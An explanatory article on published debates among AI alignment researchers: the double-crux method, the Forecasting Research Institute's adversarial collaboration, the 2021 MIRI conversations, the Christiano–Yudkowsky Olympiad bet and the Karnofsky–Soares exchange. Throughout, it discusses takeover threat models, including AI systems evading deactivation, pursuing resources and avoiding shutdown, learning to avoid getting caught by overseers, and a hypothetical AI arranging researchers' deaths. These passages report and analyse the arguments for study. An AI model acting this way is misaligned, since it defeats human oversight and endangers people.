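# Published disagreement dialogues between AI alignment researchers

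## What a crux is, and why researchers publish their arguments

Some researchers who study the dangers of advanced AI think it will more likely than not cause human extinction, while others who have read the same arguments put the chance well below 1%. Since 2021, a number of these researchers have debated a named opponent in writing and published the exchange, often at great length. Most of them wanted to find the specific questions behind their overall disagreement.

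Three terms recur in these exchanges. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. Writers call a gradual takeoff soft and a sudden one hard. Timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability.

### Cruxes and double cruxes

The vocabulary comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Californian nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills in workshops. Its instructors developed a technique they named double crux, and in January 2017 Duncan Sabien explained it on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI.

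In CFAR's account, two people who disagree about a statement A look for a second statement B that they also disagree about. The person who believes A would give it up on learning that B is false, and the person who rejects A would accept it on learning that B is true. In the essay's example, A is that pupils should wear uniforms, and B is that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge each other by their clothes. Finding B is progress even if neither person can settle it, because they now agree about what A depends on. Ideally B is also closer to something observable than A was. If it isn't, they look for a statement C that B depends on, and continue until they reach a question that somebody could research or test.

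The pair first define their terms. Each then lists their own cruxes before hearing the other's, and they compare lists. Once they have a candidate, each imagines that it turned out the other way and checks whether that would change their mind. CFAR concedes that the search for cruxes is the weakest part of what it teaches. Some beliefs have no single crux. A belief might rest on eight considerations, any five of which would be enough to support it. A reader of *Double Crux* on LessWrong wondered instead whether the crux might matter less than having something to work at besides winning. If so, a dialogue could help its participants even if they never found a crux.

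CFAR's definition is all or nothing, but people who argue about AI mostly think in probabilities. For them, a crux is a question whose answer would substantially change one person's view. A double crux is a crux for both people, and its answer would bring their views closer together.

Ana and Ben, two invented researchers, disagree about how likely AI is to cause a global catastrophe this century. Ana gives it a 10% chance and Ben gives it 60%. Each says what they would believe if three questions were answered yes or no by 2030.

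| Question | Ana (now 10%): if yes / if no | Ben (now 60%): if yes / if no | Gap (now 50 points): if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do independent testers catch an AI system evading shutdown? | 42% / 2% | 78% / 18% | 36 / 16 |
| Do alignment researchers agree on a solution in theory? | 10% / 10% | 15% / 75% | 5 / 65 |
| Does the US economy grow by 4% a year? | 10% / 10% | 61% / 59% | 51 / 49 |

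The shutdown question is a double crux because the answer would change both people's views a lot, and either answer would bring them closer together. The theoretical solution is a crux only for Ben, and a "no" would move the two further apart. Economic growth isn't a crux for either of them, no matter how often they argue about it.

The figures in each cell have to average out to the person's starting estimate, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. Ana thinks the shutdown question has a 20% chance of a yes, and 20% of 42% plus 80% of 2% is the 10% she started from. Ben thinks a yes is 70% likely, and his figures average out to 60% in the same way. So a person can expect the answer to change their estimate, but can't expect it to raise or lower that estimate on average.

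### Why publish, and in what form

Many of these researchers know one another and could argue in private. One reason they publish is that outsiders would otherwise see only their conclusions. *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk* (x-risk is short for existential risk) describes this problem from the perspective of a self-described outsider who could not tell exactly where people in the field disagreed. Publication also puts positions on record, so readers can compare them with events a few years later.

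An essay would do both of those things, but an essayist has no partner to ask questions. CFAR describes the tedium of listening to a ten-minute proof of a side point that could never have changed one's mind. An essayist can bore readers this way without finding out. A partner can interrupt, say that the point is irrelevant to them, and ask about the step the essayist skipped.

Double crux requires people to show where their own beliefs are weakest, but publishing gives them an audience, which brings some temptation to score points and hide in ambiguity instead. CFAR contrasts double crux with public political debate, where speakers do both.

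Whoever sets up a dialogue also has to choose its form and decide what to publish. In a live exchange, a misunderstanding may last only a minute, but nobody has long to think. Slow correspondence gives people that time, though a misreading can go uncorrected for pages. A moderator can bring the discussion back to the point or press for a prediction, but this also influences which disagreement gets attention. A raw log, published nearly as the participants typed it, includes the false starts and takes hours to read. An agreed summary, written afterwards and checked by both sides, is far shorter but leaves out most of the evidence of how the discussion went. The Late 2021 MIRI Conversations, organized around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, consist largely of raw logs, while Holden Karnofsky's 2023 account of an exchange with Nate Soares is an agreed summary. LessWrong later built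 a Dialogues feature into its site.

These dialogues had forerunners. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether AI progress could be so sudden that one project would outpace the rest of the world. In 2019 the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell argued on Facebook about instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an AI system reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown. The research group AI Impacts also published interviews it conducted that year with people who were fairly optimistic about AI safety.

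### The Forecasting Research Institute's study

All of these leave participants and readers to judge whether they have found a crux. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, tried to measure this. In 2022 it had run a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters (generalists with proven forecasting records) compared estimates of threats to humanity. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side changed its views much after four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments. Critics suspected that the two sides had never properly engaged with each other.

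So FRI ran a smaller and more intensive version in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, published in March 2024. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify what evidence would change their minds. The study brought together eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of the concerned group. The question was whether, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

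The project lasted eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other side. On each call, both had to summarize the other's view and then look for cruxes. This produced about 250 ideas. FRI turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts of about an hour, nearly all with answers due by 2030.

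Rosenberg and colleagues scored the questions in two ways. Value of information is how much a person expects an answer to change their own forecast, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. A question about an event that would greatly change a skeptic's forecast therefore scores low if the skeptic thinks the event is almost impossible. Value of discrimination is how much an answer should shrink the gap between two people's forecasts. A negative score means the answer should widen the gap.

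The best question for closing the gap was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could replicate on their own, acquire resources and evade deactivation. This is close to Ana and Ben's first question. Some version of it was the strongest shared crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a skeptic with a concerned participant.

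The median pair on this measure shows how small the effect was. Blake (an alias), a skeptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael, from the concerned group, put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If the answer were yes, Blake's estimate would barely change and Yael's would rise to 30.5%, widening the gap to about 30 points. If it were no, Yael's would fall to 19.4%, narrowing the gap to about 19. Blake gave a yes a 15% chance, and Yael gave it 31.5%. The study combines these into a single 22%, using the geometric mean of their odds, which gives an expected gap of 21.48 points, 5.35% less than before. Recalculating from the rounded figures gives about 21.7, so the result is only precise enough to report as "about 5%". The same method applied to Ana and Ben's first question would cut their gap from 50 points to about 25.

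Most of the expected narrowing comes from the concerned group relaxing a little if the testers find nothing, rather than from both sides moving toward each other. The median skeptic would have gone from 0.1% to 1% if the testers had found something, but gave that only a 1% chance.

Other favorite topics did worse. Whether US growth would average 4% a year to 2030 had no value for the median person in either group. The most divisive question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that their estimate of the risk had halved. Four of the five (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) had taken part in the 2021 MIRI conversations. A yes would lower the median concerned participant's estimate from 25% to 6% and leave the median skeptic's unchanged. Skeptics also looked to people who reason as they do, and cared most about whether superforecasters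 would change their minds.

Views hardly moved during the project. The skeptics' median forecast went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Not all of this change came from the arguments, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts credited the policy response to AI that spring, just after GPT-4 came out. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason the groups still disagreed, because each could list the other's best arguments fairly accurately. Rosenberg and colleagues allow that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach.

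The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* places more of the disagreement in the long run and in what people count as evidence. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Their median probabilities for a wider set of bad outcomes over a thousand years were much closer, at 40% and 30%. The concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the skeptics distrusted. One reader thought this might have little to do with temperament, since anyone predicting a break with precedent has the historical record against them and has to argue from theory. Another replied that long, complicated arguments about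 the future are usually wrong, whatever people's reasons for making them.

The discouraging 5% is partly a matter of arithmetic. A person at 0.1% cannot coherently expect more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%, so no question will look very informative to a typical skeptic. The study also scored questions one at a time, and several surprises together might have a larger effect. Better questions may exist too. In a sister project, the Forecasting Research Institute built questions from structured interviews with experts. It found those due in 2030 nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms, though only eight superforecasters did the rating.

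A more serious worry is that people may not know what would change their minds. When the concerned group had ten minutes to forecast, their median rose to 37% if two escalating AI disasters happened before 2030. When they had an hour, their median on nearly the same question was 17%, below their starting forecast. Concerned participants also often said that new AI policies would not shift their views much, but several then shifted because of policy. Every search for cruxes, including the informal ones in published dialogues, relies on this kind of self-report.

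Collaborations in other fields have shifted people's beliefs somewhat more. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had worked with an intellectual opponent, about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% that they had not, and 41% that it was complicated. Some of those scholars had new studies of their own to consider, while FRI's participants had mostly each other's arguments.

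Most of the 2023 questions are still open, but the earlier tournament now has some results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, released in September 2025, covers 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, so an outsider cannot yet use their track records to decide whom to believe about 2100.

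FRI has since moved to a much larger group. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gathers monthly forecasts from 339 experts, and attributes roughly half of the total variation to disagreement between them and half to each expert's own uncertainty. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers the fourth wave, which was about using AI to speed up AI research, a mechanism central to arguments about takeoff. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth, in which the panel returned for the first time to a question from its opening round in the summer of 2025.

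## The Late 2021 MIRI Conversations

In September 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest groups working on alignment, set up several channels on the chat platform Discord so its researchers could argue with people less pessimistic than they were. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, did most of the arguing for its side. His first opponent was Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher who was unsure how hard the problem would be. Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, moderated. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra, Carl Shulman and Rohin Shah joined later. Yudkowsky opened the first session by saying that alignment is "really actually quite extremely difficult" and that he hoped they could settle the matter that day.

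The conversations fill twelve logs and did not resolve the participants' disagreements. The participants typed live, in blocks of about 90 minutes, while spectators read along and commented. Between sessions, Ngo and Soares wrote summaries in shared documents, and the others annotated them. Rob Bensinger of MIRI lightly edited the logs and posted them as a sequence called *2021 MIRI Conversations*. In Ngo and Yudkowsky's first conversation, he fixed typos and a few confusing sentences, reordered some messages, and removed the names of people who preferred not to appear. MIRI describes the transcripts as "deliberately highly unedited and raw". The logs came out between November 2021 and the end of February 2022, followed by a thread in which readers could question the participants.

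### Pivotal acts and the shallow theorem prover

Yudkowsky predicted that, in the best case, only a few groups would have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, for the first three months to two years. After that, he thought, too many people would be able to destroy the world by turning up the power of their systems. Somebody would therefore have to use an early AGI to stop everyone else from building a catastrophic one. He calls this a pivotal act. His stock example is building self-replicating nanomachines that melt every GPU, the type of chip on which AI runs. The example conveyed how drastic the act would have to be, but he wasn't proposing it and said he had something easier to align in mind.

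Ngo suggested a gentler pivotal act, in which the AI makes progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky replied that this would already require extreme levels of alignment, so anyone capable of it should carry out some easier pivotal act first. He considered solving alignment more dangerous than designing nanomachines, because it would mean letting the AI write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. Ngo wrote that this "seems like a crux on my end," since much of his optimism depended on AIs doing most of the alignment work before they became dangerous.

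Ngo and Yudkowsky spent the rest of the session on the more basic question of whether an AI could be highly intelligent without being good at pursuing goals. Ngo thought that an AI trained mainly to understand and predict the world might lack the mental machinery that humans use to pursue goals, so it could be much more intelligent than a person and much less of an agent. Yudkowsky thought that understanding the world and pursuing goals shared a core, which he called consequentialism, meaning a search through possible courses of action for ones that lead to a high-scoring outcome. He compared this to driving, where nobody can train a system to be very good at driving red cars without bringing it close to driving blue ones. Soares later compared a plan to a laser that has to correct for fog and mirrors to reliably hit a distant target. In his comparison, humans who try to shut the AI down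 or redirect it are also obstacles that the plan has to correct for.

Ngo then asked whether Yudkowsky's model ruled out an AI that made dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky said it didn't. If aliens offered an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous claim in number theory, he thought it might be possible to build a "shallow" mind that could find one. It would combine a vast memory of proof patterns with a deep search, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. He wasn't sure this would work, but he would switch to that line of research at once if a theorem could save the world.

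Yudkowsky objected that no theorem would save the world. He and Ngo listed the difficulties that science adds to mathematics. Humans, rather than a proof checker, have to understand and judge the answers. The AI has to form hypotheses about the real world, which requires a model of it. It may also have to design experiments, which means planning actions for their consequences. Ngo saw all of these as matters of degree. He imagined an AI that does good experimental work for a few days but loses track of what it is doing after a week, because nobody trained it to keep going. Yudkowsky granted that such limits could reduce the danger somewhat, but kept asking what anyone would do with the weakened system, since a safe system would not be enough unless it could save the world.

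Ngo had named his crux almost immediately, but the two still couldn't resolve it, partly because Yudkowsky couldn't explain the common core to Ngo's satisfaction. Yudkowsky said that people would need something like homework exercises to see it, and that he hadn't worked out which ones to set. He was also unwilling to describe how he thought AGI would work, because a correct theory would help people build it and an argument from an incorrect one would be unsound. This left Ngo to take a good deal on trust. Ngo had no specific pivotal act he was ready to defend, and ended the first session by saying he should think of some.

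Ngo and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what past evidence showed. In their second conversation, on September 14, they returned to the 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, in which Yudkowsky had emphasized recursive self-improvement, where an AI repeatedly redesigns itself to be smarter. Deep learning then produced powerful systems without it. Ngo concluded that neat abstractions turn out to be messier in practice, and that consequentialism might too. Yudkowsky answered that he had made a correct argument about the wrong subject. He said self-improvement would still matter later, but simply adding computing power had worked first. Partway through, Ngo said he was "significantly less confident" about how much they disagreed on AI cognition. Soares proposed two cruxes: whether "non-scary" thinking could end the period of danger, and whether there would be a long period with such AI to study before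 the frightening kind arrived.

Ngo and Yudkowsky held their last conversation of the series on October 4 and spent much of it looking for a test whose outcome they would predict differently. Ngo proposed giving a person at the 10th percentile of intelligence an economics textbook for a month, then quizzing both that person and GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time. Yudkowsky thought the comparison was unfair because GPT-3 hadn't learned from a textbook. He also thought it was irrelevant, because remixing sentences about economics had as little to do with scientific talent as a calculator's arithmetic. He allowed that a later model might hold its own against an economics professor if it used points somebody had already made. He also didn't rule out narrow AIs writing papers that passed peer review, since he had little faith in peer review. Ngo called this a reasonable position that made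 it harder to find "tests that we have opposing predictions on". They came closest with Yudkowsky's guess that AI without much general intelligence would remain worse at science than a "village idiot", which Ngo considered a strong prediction.

AI has since gone well beyond the theorem prover they were discussing. Language models were writing complete proofs of competition problems by 2025, and in 2026 AI systems solved problems that professional mathematicians had left open. So AI can do original mathematics without a catastrophe following, but Yudkowsky had said that his model allowed this. The proofs don't vindicate Ngo's idea of intelligence with little agency either. Both men were picturing a mind that did mathematics and not much else, whereas today's language models are general systems that also write software and work as agents. If anything, this combination of abilities fits the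 comparison with red and blue cars. Ngo seems to have been right that there would be a period when AIs did valuable research and hadn't taken over. His crux in 2021 was whether AIs could use that period to solve alignment, where no proof checker can confirm the answer, and the new mathematics doesn't settle that question.

### Soft takeoff, hard takeoff and the search for a bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how suddenly AI would become powerful. In MIRI's summary, Christiano argued for a soft takeoff. He thought the basic technology for AGI already existed in systems such as GPT-3, and that steadily adding computing power over the coming decades would gradually and predictably increase its impact. Yudkowsky argued for a hard takeoff. He thought that nobody yet knew how to build AGI, that its arrival would be hard to foresee, and that once it arrived it would very quickly be able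 to save or destroy the world.

When Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky resumed the argument later in September, their main example was the Wright brothers' first aeroplane. Yudkowsky argued that earlier machines hadn't flown, and nobody could have predicted from trends in the travel industry that this one would. Cotra, who had written a forecast of AI timelines for the funder Open Philanthropy, explained Christiano's view of the same event. The first aeroplane was a poor one, and aircraft changed travel only after decades of investment. In his view, AI had already had its equivalent moment, perhaps in 2012 with the image-recognition network AlexNet, and was now in the long period of improvement. Christiano expected smooth progress only in quantities that many people were working to improve, such as the cost of a mile traveled, and hardly anyone before the Wrights had been competing on height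 flown.

Shulman added that some acceleration near the end was likely anyway, as AI began to speed up AI research. A secret algorithm that also produced an enormous leap, with no cruder versions before it, would be a "separate, additional miracle" at exactly the same time. Bensinger doubted that people could learn much about this from the history of bridges and steamships. He argued that how crude the first AGI is depends on physical facts about AGI, and he thought human brains or GPT-3 would teach people more about those facts.

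A bet would have forced both sides to be specific, and Christiano had offered to bet on almost any quantity Yudkowsky chose. But each thought his own view fitted the present world. Yudkowsky predicted that he would point to a trend, Christiano would agree to bet on its continuing, and Yudkowsky would protest that it was his trend. Cotra suggested betting on how many of a basket of performance measures would break from their trends within two or three years. Yudkowsky was pessimistic about settling the terms. He also expected measurable trends to continue in the short run, partly because developers train their systems to do well on whatever people measure.

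Their larger disagreements were hard to bet on for another reason. Yudkowsky named events he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the end of the world, or someone spending $10 trillion to train a single model. Christiano was willing to bet on rapid growth, but Yudkowsky could win only once the end was too near for four more years of growth, which would leave little time to use the winnings. Christiano didn't expect the $10 trillion model before the dangerous period either.

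### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find a question to bet on in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for the world's best high-school mathematicians. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) sets out the terms. Christiano gave an AI less than an 8% chance of winning a gold medal under the contest's time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. Christiano also gave an AI less than a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, which he defined by a rule that usually picked the sixth.

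They staked credibility rather than money, and measured it in bits, where one bit doubles a person's standing relative to the other's. The winner gains according to how much more probability he gave to what happened:

- If an AI wins gold, Yudkowsky gains log₂(16/8) = 1 bit.
- If none does, Christiano gains log₂(92/84) ≈ 0.13, or about an eighth of a bit.

An observer who began by trusting them equally would then give Yudkowsky twice Christiano's weight, or Christiano about 1.1 times Yudkowsky's, depending on the result. Readers objected that this was far too large an update from one contest. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much, since neither of them had thought about the question very carefully. Each man could expect, by his own forecast, to gain only 0.04 or 0.05 of a bit.

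In July 2025, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 of the 42 points, exactly enough for gold, so Yudkowsky won. A reader commented under the original post that the prediction market on the question resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming". Both models solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth, which was the hardest under Christiano's rule, so the outcome he had given a 4% chance did not happen that year.

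Christiano had warned that the result would mostly test his intuition about a field he had never worked in. He and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems, so they could learn little about the nature of intelligence from a medal. There was hardly any trend to extrapolate. Few people had invested in the area, so it was a poor test of his belief that progress is smooth in crowded fields. Theorem proving also mattered too little to the economy to test his expectation of heavy investment before AGI. One reader of the post commented that they had by then lost track of which underlying models the two men disagreed about.

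Yet he had also said that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. These are large changes, so the Olympiad was a crux for him in the sense used here. But with only an 8% chance of a medal, he would have had to lower his 30% only to about 28% to be consistent if no AI won. He gave no matching figures for Yudkowsky, so it is unclear whether this was ever a double crux.

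The medal may have been less impressive than it looked. *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, attributes this to an odd set of problems. On a difficulty scale that runs up to about 50, Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25 and the unsolved one 50. A Google model had already solved a problem rated 30 that May, and a more specialized Google system had solved one rated 40 in 2024. Epoch AI considered reliability the real advance, since the models wrote five complete proofs without a logical gap and had only one submission each.

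Christiano had partly anticipated this. He wrote that one of the four contests might well have an easy set of problems, so he gave AI a higher chance of winning gold than of solving the hardest problem. A commenter who had served on the jury of a similar competition thought the gap should be even wider, estimating that a purpose-built program might have scored 35 points on the 2015 paper without coming close to solving the sixth problem. But Epoch AI was judging progress against what AI could do a few months earlier, while the bet was about what seemed likely in 2022. Christiano still thought gold very unlikely after allowing for an easy year.

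### Criticism of the logs

Yudkowsky was among the first to criticize the format. In notes he added before publication, he wrote that he often appeared to be dodging because he had come with things to say and Ngo had come with questions. He thought that most of the answers came later, and that it would have looked better if both had begun by stating their positions. He also asked readers not to report any one argument as his "main idea", because what he argued depended on where the other person was stuck. He thought "Eliezer replied that" would be more accurate. He had reason to worry about being misreported. In his first summary, Ngo had him saying that alignment techniques "will not be good enough". Yudkowsky objected that this amounted to "lying down and dying", and Ngo changed the wording to reflect what he meant, which was that they weren't on course to be good enough.

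Other readers wanted more structure. Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, a set of reading notes, complains that the second conversation spent too long on how to reason and too little on AI, that Ngo seldom said what he believed, and that Soares should have intervened more. Ngo had explained during that session that he was mostly trying to clarify Yudkowsky's models, and he wrote up his own case on September 25. That didn't satisfy the same reader, who had to reread it to work out what his case was. The reader still came away with the two cruxes Soares had proposed, so his moderation seems to have helped somewhat.

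no77e, in *no77e s shortform*, called it a waste that nobody had used double crux systematically. The participants did ask each other about cruxes throughout, but they never took the step of listing their own separately and comparing the lists. That might have shown sooner that Ngo's crux was about alignment research and that Yudkowsky's was about whether any safe system could perform a pivotal act. It probably wouldn't have ended the dispute, given how little the Forecasting Research Institute's participants moved after eight weeks of exactly this kind of work.

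The length of the conversations was also a problem. The first session alone took about three and a half hours, including a break. *Voting Results for the 2021 Review* ranks the first log tenth of 149 in the LessWrong users' vote on the best posts of 2021, the "Takeoff Speeds" debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano 49th, and the second Ngo conversation 100th. *Prizes for the 2021 Review* calls the first log "fairly hard to read" and short on digestible takeaways, but awards it a prize for starting some of the most important conversations in the field. The logs also helped inspire LessWrong's Dialogues feature.

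Many people must have met the arguments through summaries. In the Alignment Newsletter that January, Shah (2022) reduced Yudkowsky's case to a few numbered steps, carefully introducing them as his argument "in this dialogue". Shah had sent drafts to both men for checking, and remarked in an email included in *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022) that conversations are much harder to summarize accurately than papers. The blogger Scott Alexander took the debate to a wider audience in *Practically-A-Book Review*, on Astral Codex Ten.

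In a later LessWrong review, someone who had helped with an early version of the first log found Yudkowsky's arguments convincing and important but "kind of closed off". Anyone who accepted them was left with little idea what to do next, and many people in the field had jobs and funding that depended on the arguments being false. The reviewer wanted to see people who already agreed with Yudkowsky discuss what followed from his arguments. Another reader replied that Yudkowsky was simply wrong, because GPT models had shown that considerable intelligence was possible without agency. The same reader feared that economic pressure would lead people to hand control to agents anyway, and AI companies now sell their models largely as agents.

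Ngo came to doubt that more debate would help. In a passage quoted in the closing question thread, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, he wrote that more debate would probably "hit those same underlying disagreements", which concerned how far to trust very abstract ideas. He thought it would be more productive to understand Yudkowsky's worldview well enough to rederive its conclusions, and then to find new explanations that led to clearer cruxes. Christiano, answering a related question in the thread, blamed moderate differences in how he and Yudkowsky thought and large differences in how they communicated.

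Soares still believed that discussing a hopeful future in full detail could make progress. He argued that people who describe such a future one feature at a time may not notice that the features are incompatible, just as someone might claim to be imagining a number that is both odd and even. He asked Shah to describe in full any hopeful future he had worked out in detail, the next time Shah and Yudkowsky talked. Shah told another reader that he had already answered every request for concreteness with something fairly concrete, and offered to say more about any of his stories.

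## Karnofsky and Soares's 2023 summary, and Conjecture's discussions

In late 2022 Nate Soares read drafts of a series on AI risk by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and told him it left out one of the main reasons alignment is hard. Karnofsky wanted to understand what Soares meant, so they discussed it at length on Slack. Karnofsky then wrote a summary, which they revised until both were reasonably happy with it. Karnofsky (2023), in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, says they probably spent more time on the summary than on the discussion. He thinks this made sense because trying to state something briefly often exposes misunderstandings.

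Readers of MIRI's logs had to work out each person's position for themselves. Karnofsky labels the passages that describe Soares's views and those that describe his own, and includes Soares's reactions alongside them. Soares wrote "Seems broadly right to me!" about the premises they shared. He also endorsed the account of his own argument, though he would have worded it differently, and added qualifications in the footnotes. The drawback is that readers see very little of the exchange. Karnofsky quotes a few paragraphs and leaves much of the rest to a longer version that MIRI "might" publish.

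### An unusually safe way to train an AI

Karnofsky and Soares agreed that an AI is dangerous if it is powerful enough to disempower humanity, pursues convergent instrumental subgoals, and doesn't reliably avoid what the summary calls "pretty obviously unintended/dangerous actions", such as deploying a bioweapon. Convergent instrumental subgoals are aims useful for almost any goal, such as gaining resources, keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Reliably avoiding obviously dangerous actions is a fairly low bar, because an AI can do so without fully sharing human values or accepting shutdown in every imaginable bizarre situation.

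They also agreed on one way to build such an AI. If developers reward AIs for results and push them toward creative work that humans couldn't do, they also reward the pursuit of convergent subgoals. Developers can only punish the dangerous acts they notice, so the AI learns to avoid getting caught, which won't prevent dangerous acts once nobody can stop the AI.

They disagreed about whether some other kind of training could avoid this and still produce an AI capable of original alignment research. Soares saw a deep tension between those two goals. To examine it, Karnofsky proposed a hypothetical training run that was simple and, in his view, well toward the safe end of the range. Developers train a language model about 1,000 times the size of GPT-3 to predict text. Karnofsky and Soares assumed that this would let it stand in for today's best alignment researchers. The developers then use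 about ten rounds of reinforcement learning, which rewards desired behavior, to make it act exactly as one particular researcher would.

The summary calls this researcher Alice. She pursues some convergent subgoals, as everyone does, but would never deploy a bioweapon. Karnofsky and Soares both accepted that a fully faithful imitation of her would be safe. Karnofsky also liked that nobody would be pushing the AI toward superhuman results and that there would be few chances to reward the wrong thing.

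He said in advance what he would conclude from the answer. If this method had at least a 20% chance of producing a safe and powerful AI, many methods that were more realistic might work too, and humanity might get lucky. If the chance was 10% or less, he would think that safety required a major advance, perhaps in training methods or in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Nobody could run the experiment, but few cruxes in the 2021 conversations were this precise.

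### Why Soares expected it to fail

Soares was about 85% confident in his argument, which starts from what research requires. A shallow imitator might analyze 1,000 of a network's neurons the way Anthropic's researchers had analyzed ten. But once Alice has analyzed the neurons, she has to decide what to do next, which her plan doesn't cover. Soares thought the patterns that help at such moments are very general, such as getting an overview of the problem, gaining knowledge and options, and removing obstacles. These are all convergent subgoals. He also emphasized reflection, where a researcher asks what she is trying to do and why. An AI that does this might revise its goals as well as its research agenda.

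Another alignment researcher illustrated this in the comments with an example from their own work. After spending several weeks trying to prove a result, they concluded that it was false and had to ask what it was supposed to achieve and how else to achieve that. An AI that rethought an impossible instruction in the same way might start looking for loopholes. The commenter still gave the argument much less weight than Soares did, because they considered this kind of rethinking necessary but less central to research.

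Karnofsky describes the AI in training as a collection of "mini-AIs", each of which promotes one pattern and gains influence when it predicts successfully. Early in training, the useful patterns are shallow, for example, that Alice's favorite color is blue or that she moves on to the next neuron when she finishes one. Once the model has learned these, it can only improve by predicting her in situations that are new to her as well. It then either picks up her general problem-solving patterns or acts aimlessly, perhaps decoding the first neuron again. In the second case, it is harmless but useless for research.

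Soares expected the AI to learn these general patterns long before it reliably avoided dangerous acts, because human writing has far more examples of people gaining knowledge and overcoming obstacles than of people holding back when they could conquer the world. Alice's good behavior could also come from bad motives. If she secretly wanted to turn the world into paperclips, she still wouldn't murder strangers for their money, because that would be a poor way to get paperclips. A model that was wrong about her goals could predict her behavior just as well. And an AI that is bad at gaining options will notice that it isn't gaining any, but nothing similar would alert it to a flaw in its restraint.

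### Karnofsky's doubts and the imaginary game

Karnofsky doubted both parts of this. He thought a realistic amount of training might be enough to make an AI reliably avoid egregious acts. He also thought alignment research might need much less reflection and ambition than Soares supposed, so that an AI could do it well while being "dumb in many ways". He suspected the second doubt was the more important crux. If he came to agree with Soares about research, he would expect the AI to end up in much stranger situations, and he would then have less faith in its restraint too.

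The summary offers little support for either doubt. On how research works, Karnofsky relies on his own picture of creative thinking. He also mentions conversations with machine-learning researchers, including Paul Christiano, who he thinks understood Soares's intuition and rejected it. He calls himself "super non-confident" about that. A later LessWrong reviewer of the summary complains that Karnofsky doesn't really argue for his optimism about restraint, and calls the dispute about research mostly a battle of intuitions. The reviewer also rejects a premise that both men accepted, arguing that even an accurate imitation of a human might be unsafe, since plenty of people would abuse unlimited power. On this view, Karnofsky needs an imitation good enough to be useful but not good enough to be dangerous, and it isn't clear that one exists. The reviewer still thinks neither side has a decisive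 case.

Soares based his 85% on an imagined game in which he proposes a way for the AI to go wrong after training, and Karnofsky answers with a situation in the training data that would have corrected it. Soares then proposes a subtler failure, and so on. Soares wins if Karnofsky has to resort to exotic training data. Karnofsky wins if Soares has to suppose the AI learned unnatural concepts, or if the failure comes so late that someone could carry out a pivotal act first. Soares had played both sides in his head and thought each of them would expect to win. He admitted the game was all made up and that it would be hard to agree on whose proposals were less plausible.

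Several commenters asked for a real match, and one reader played both sides alone. The attacker first proposed an AI that kills the researchers who make AI more capable, so that neural networks are easier to interpret. The defender replied that the training data would contain plenty of arguments against this. The attacker then proposed a bureaucracy that brings about the deaths without anyone in it feeling responsible. The defender thought this was wildly unlike Alice's usual work on neurons, but the reader couldn't decide whether that showed that reflection takes an AI far beyond its training, as Soares believed, or that disaster requires an implausible story. The reader moved slightly toward Karnofsky's view but suspected that a more expert attacker might have won. The game is weak evidence for anyone who hasn't played it, because there is no agreed way to score it.

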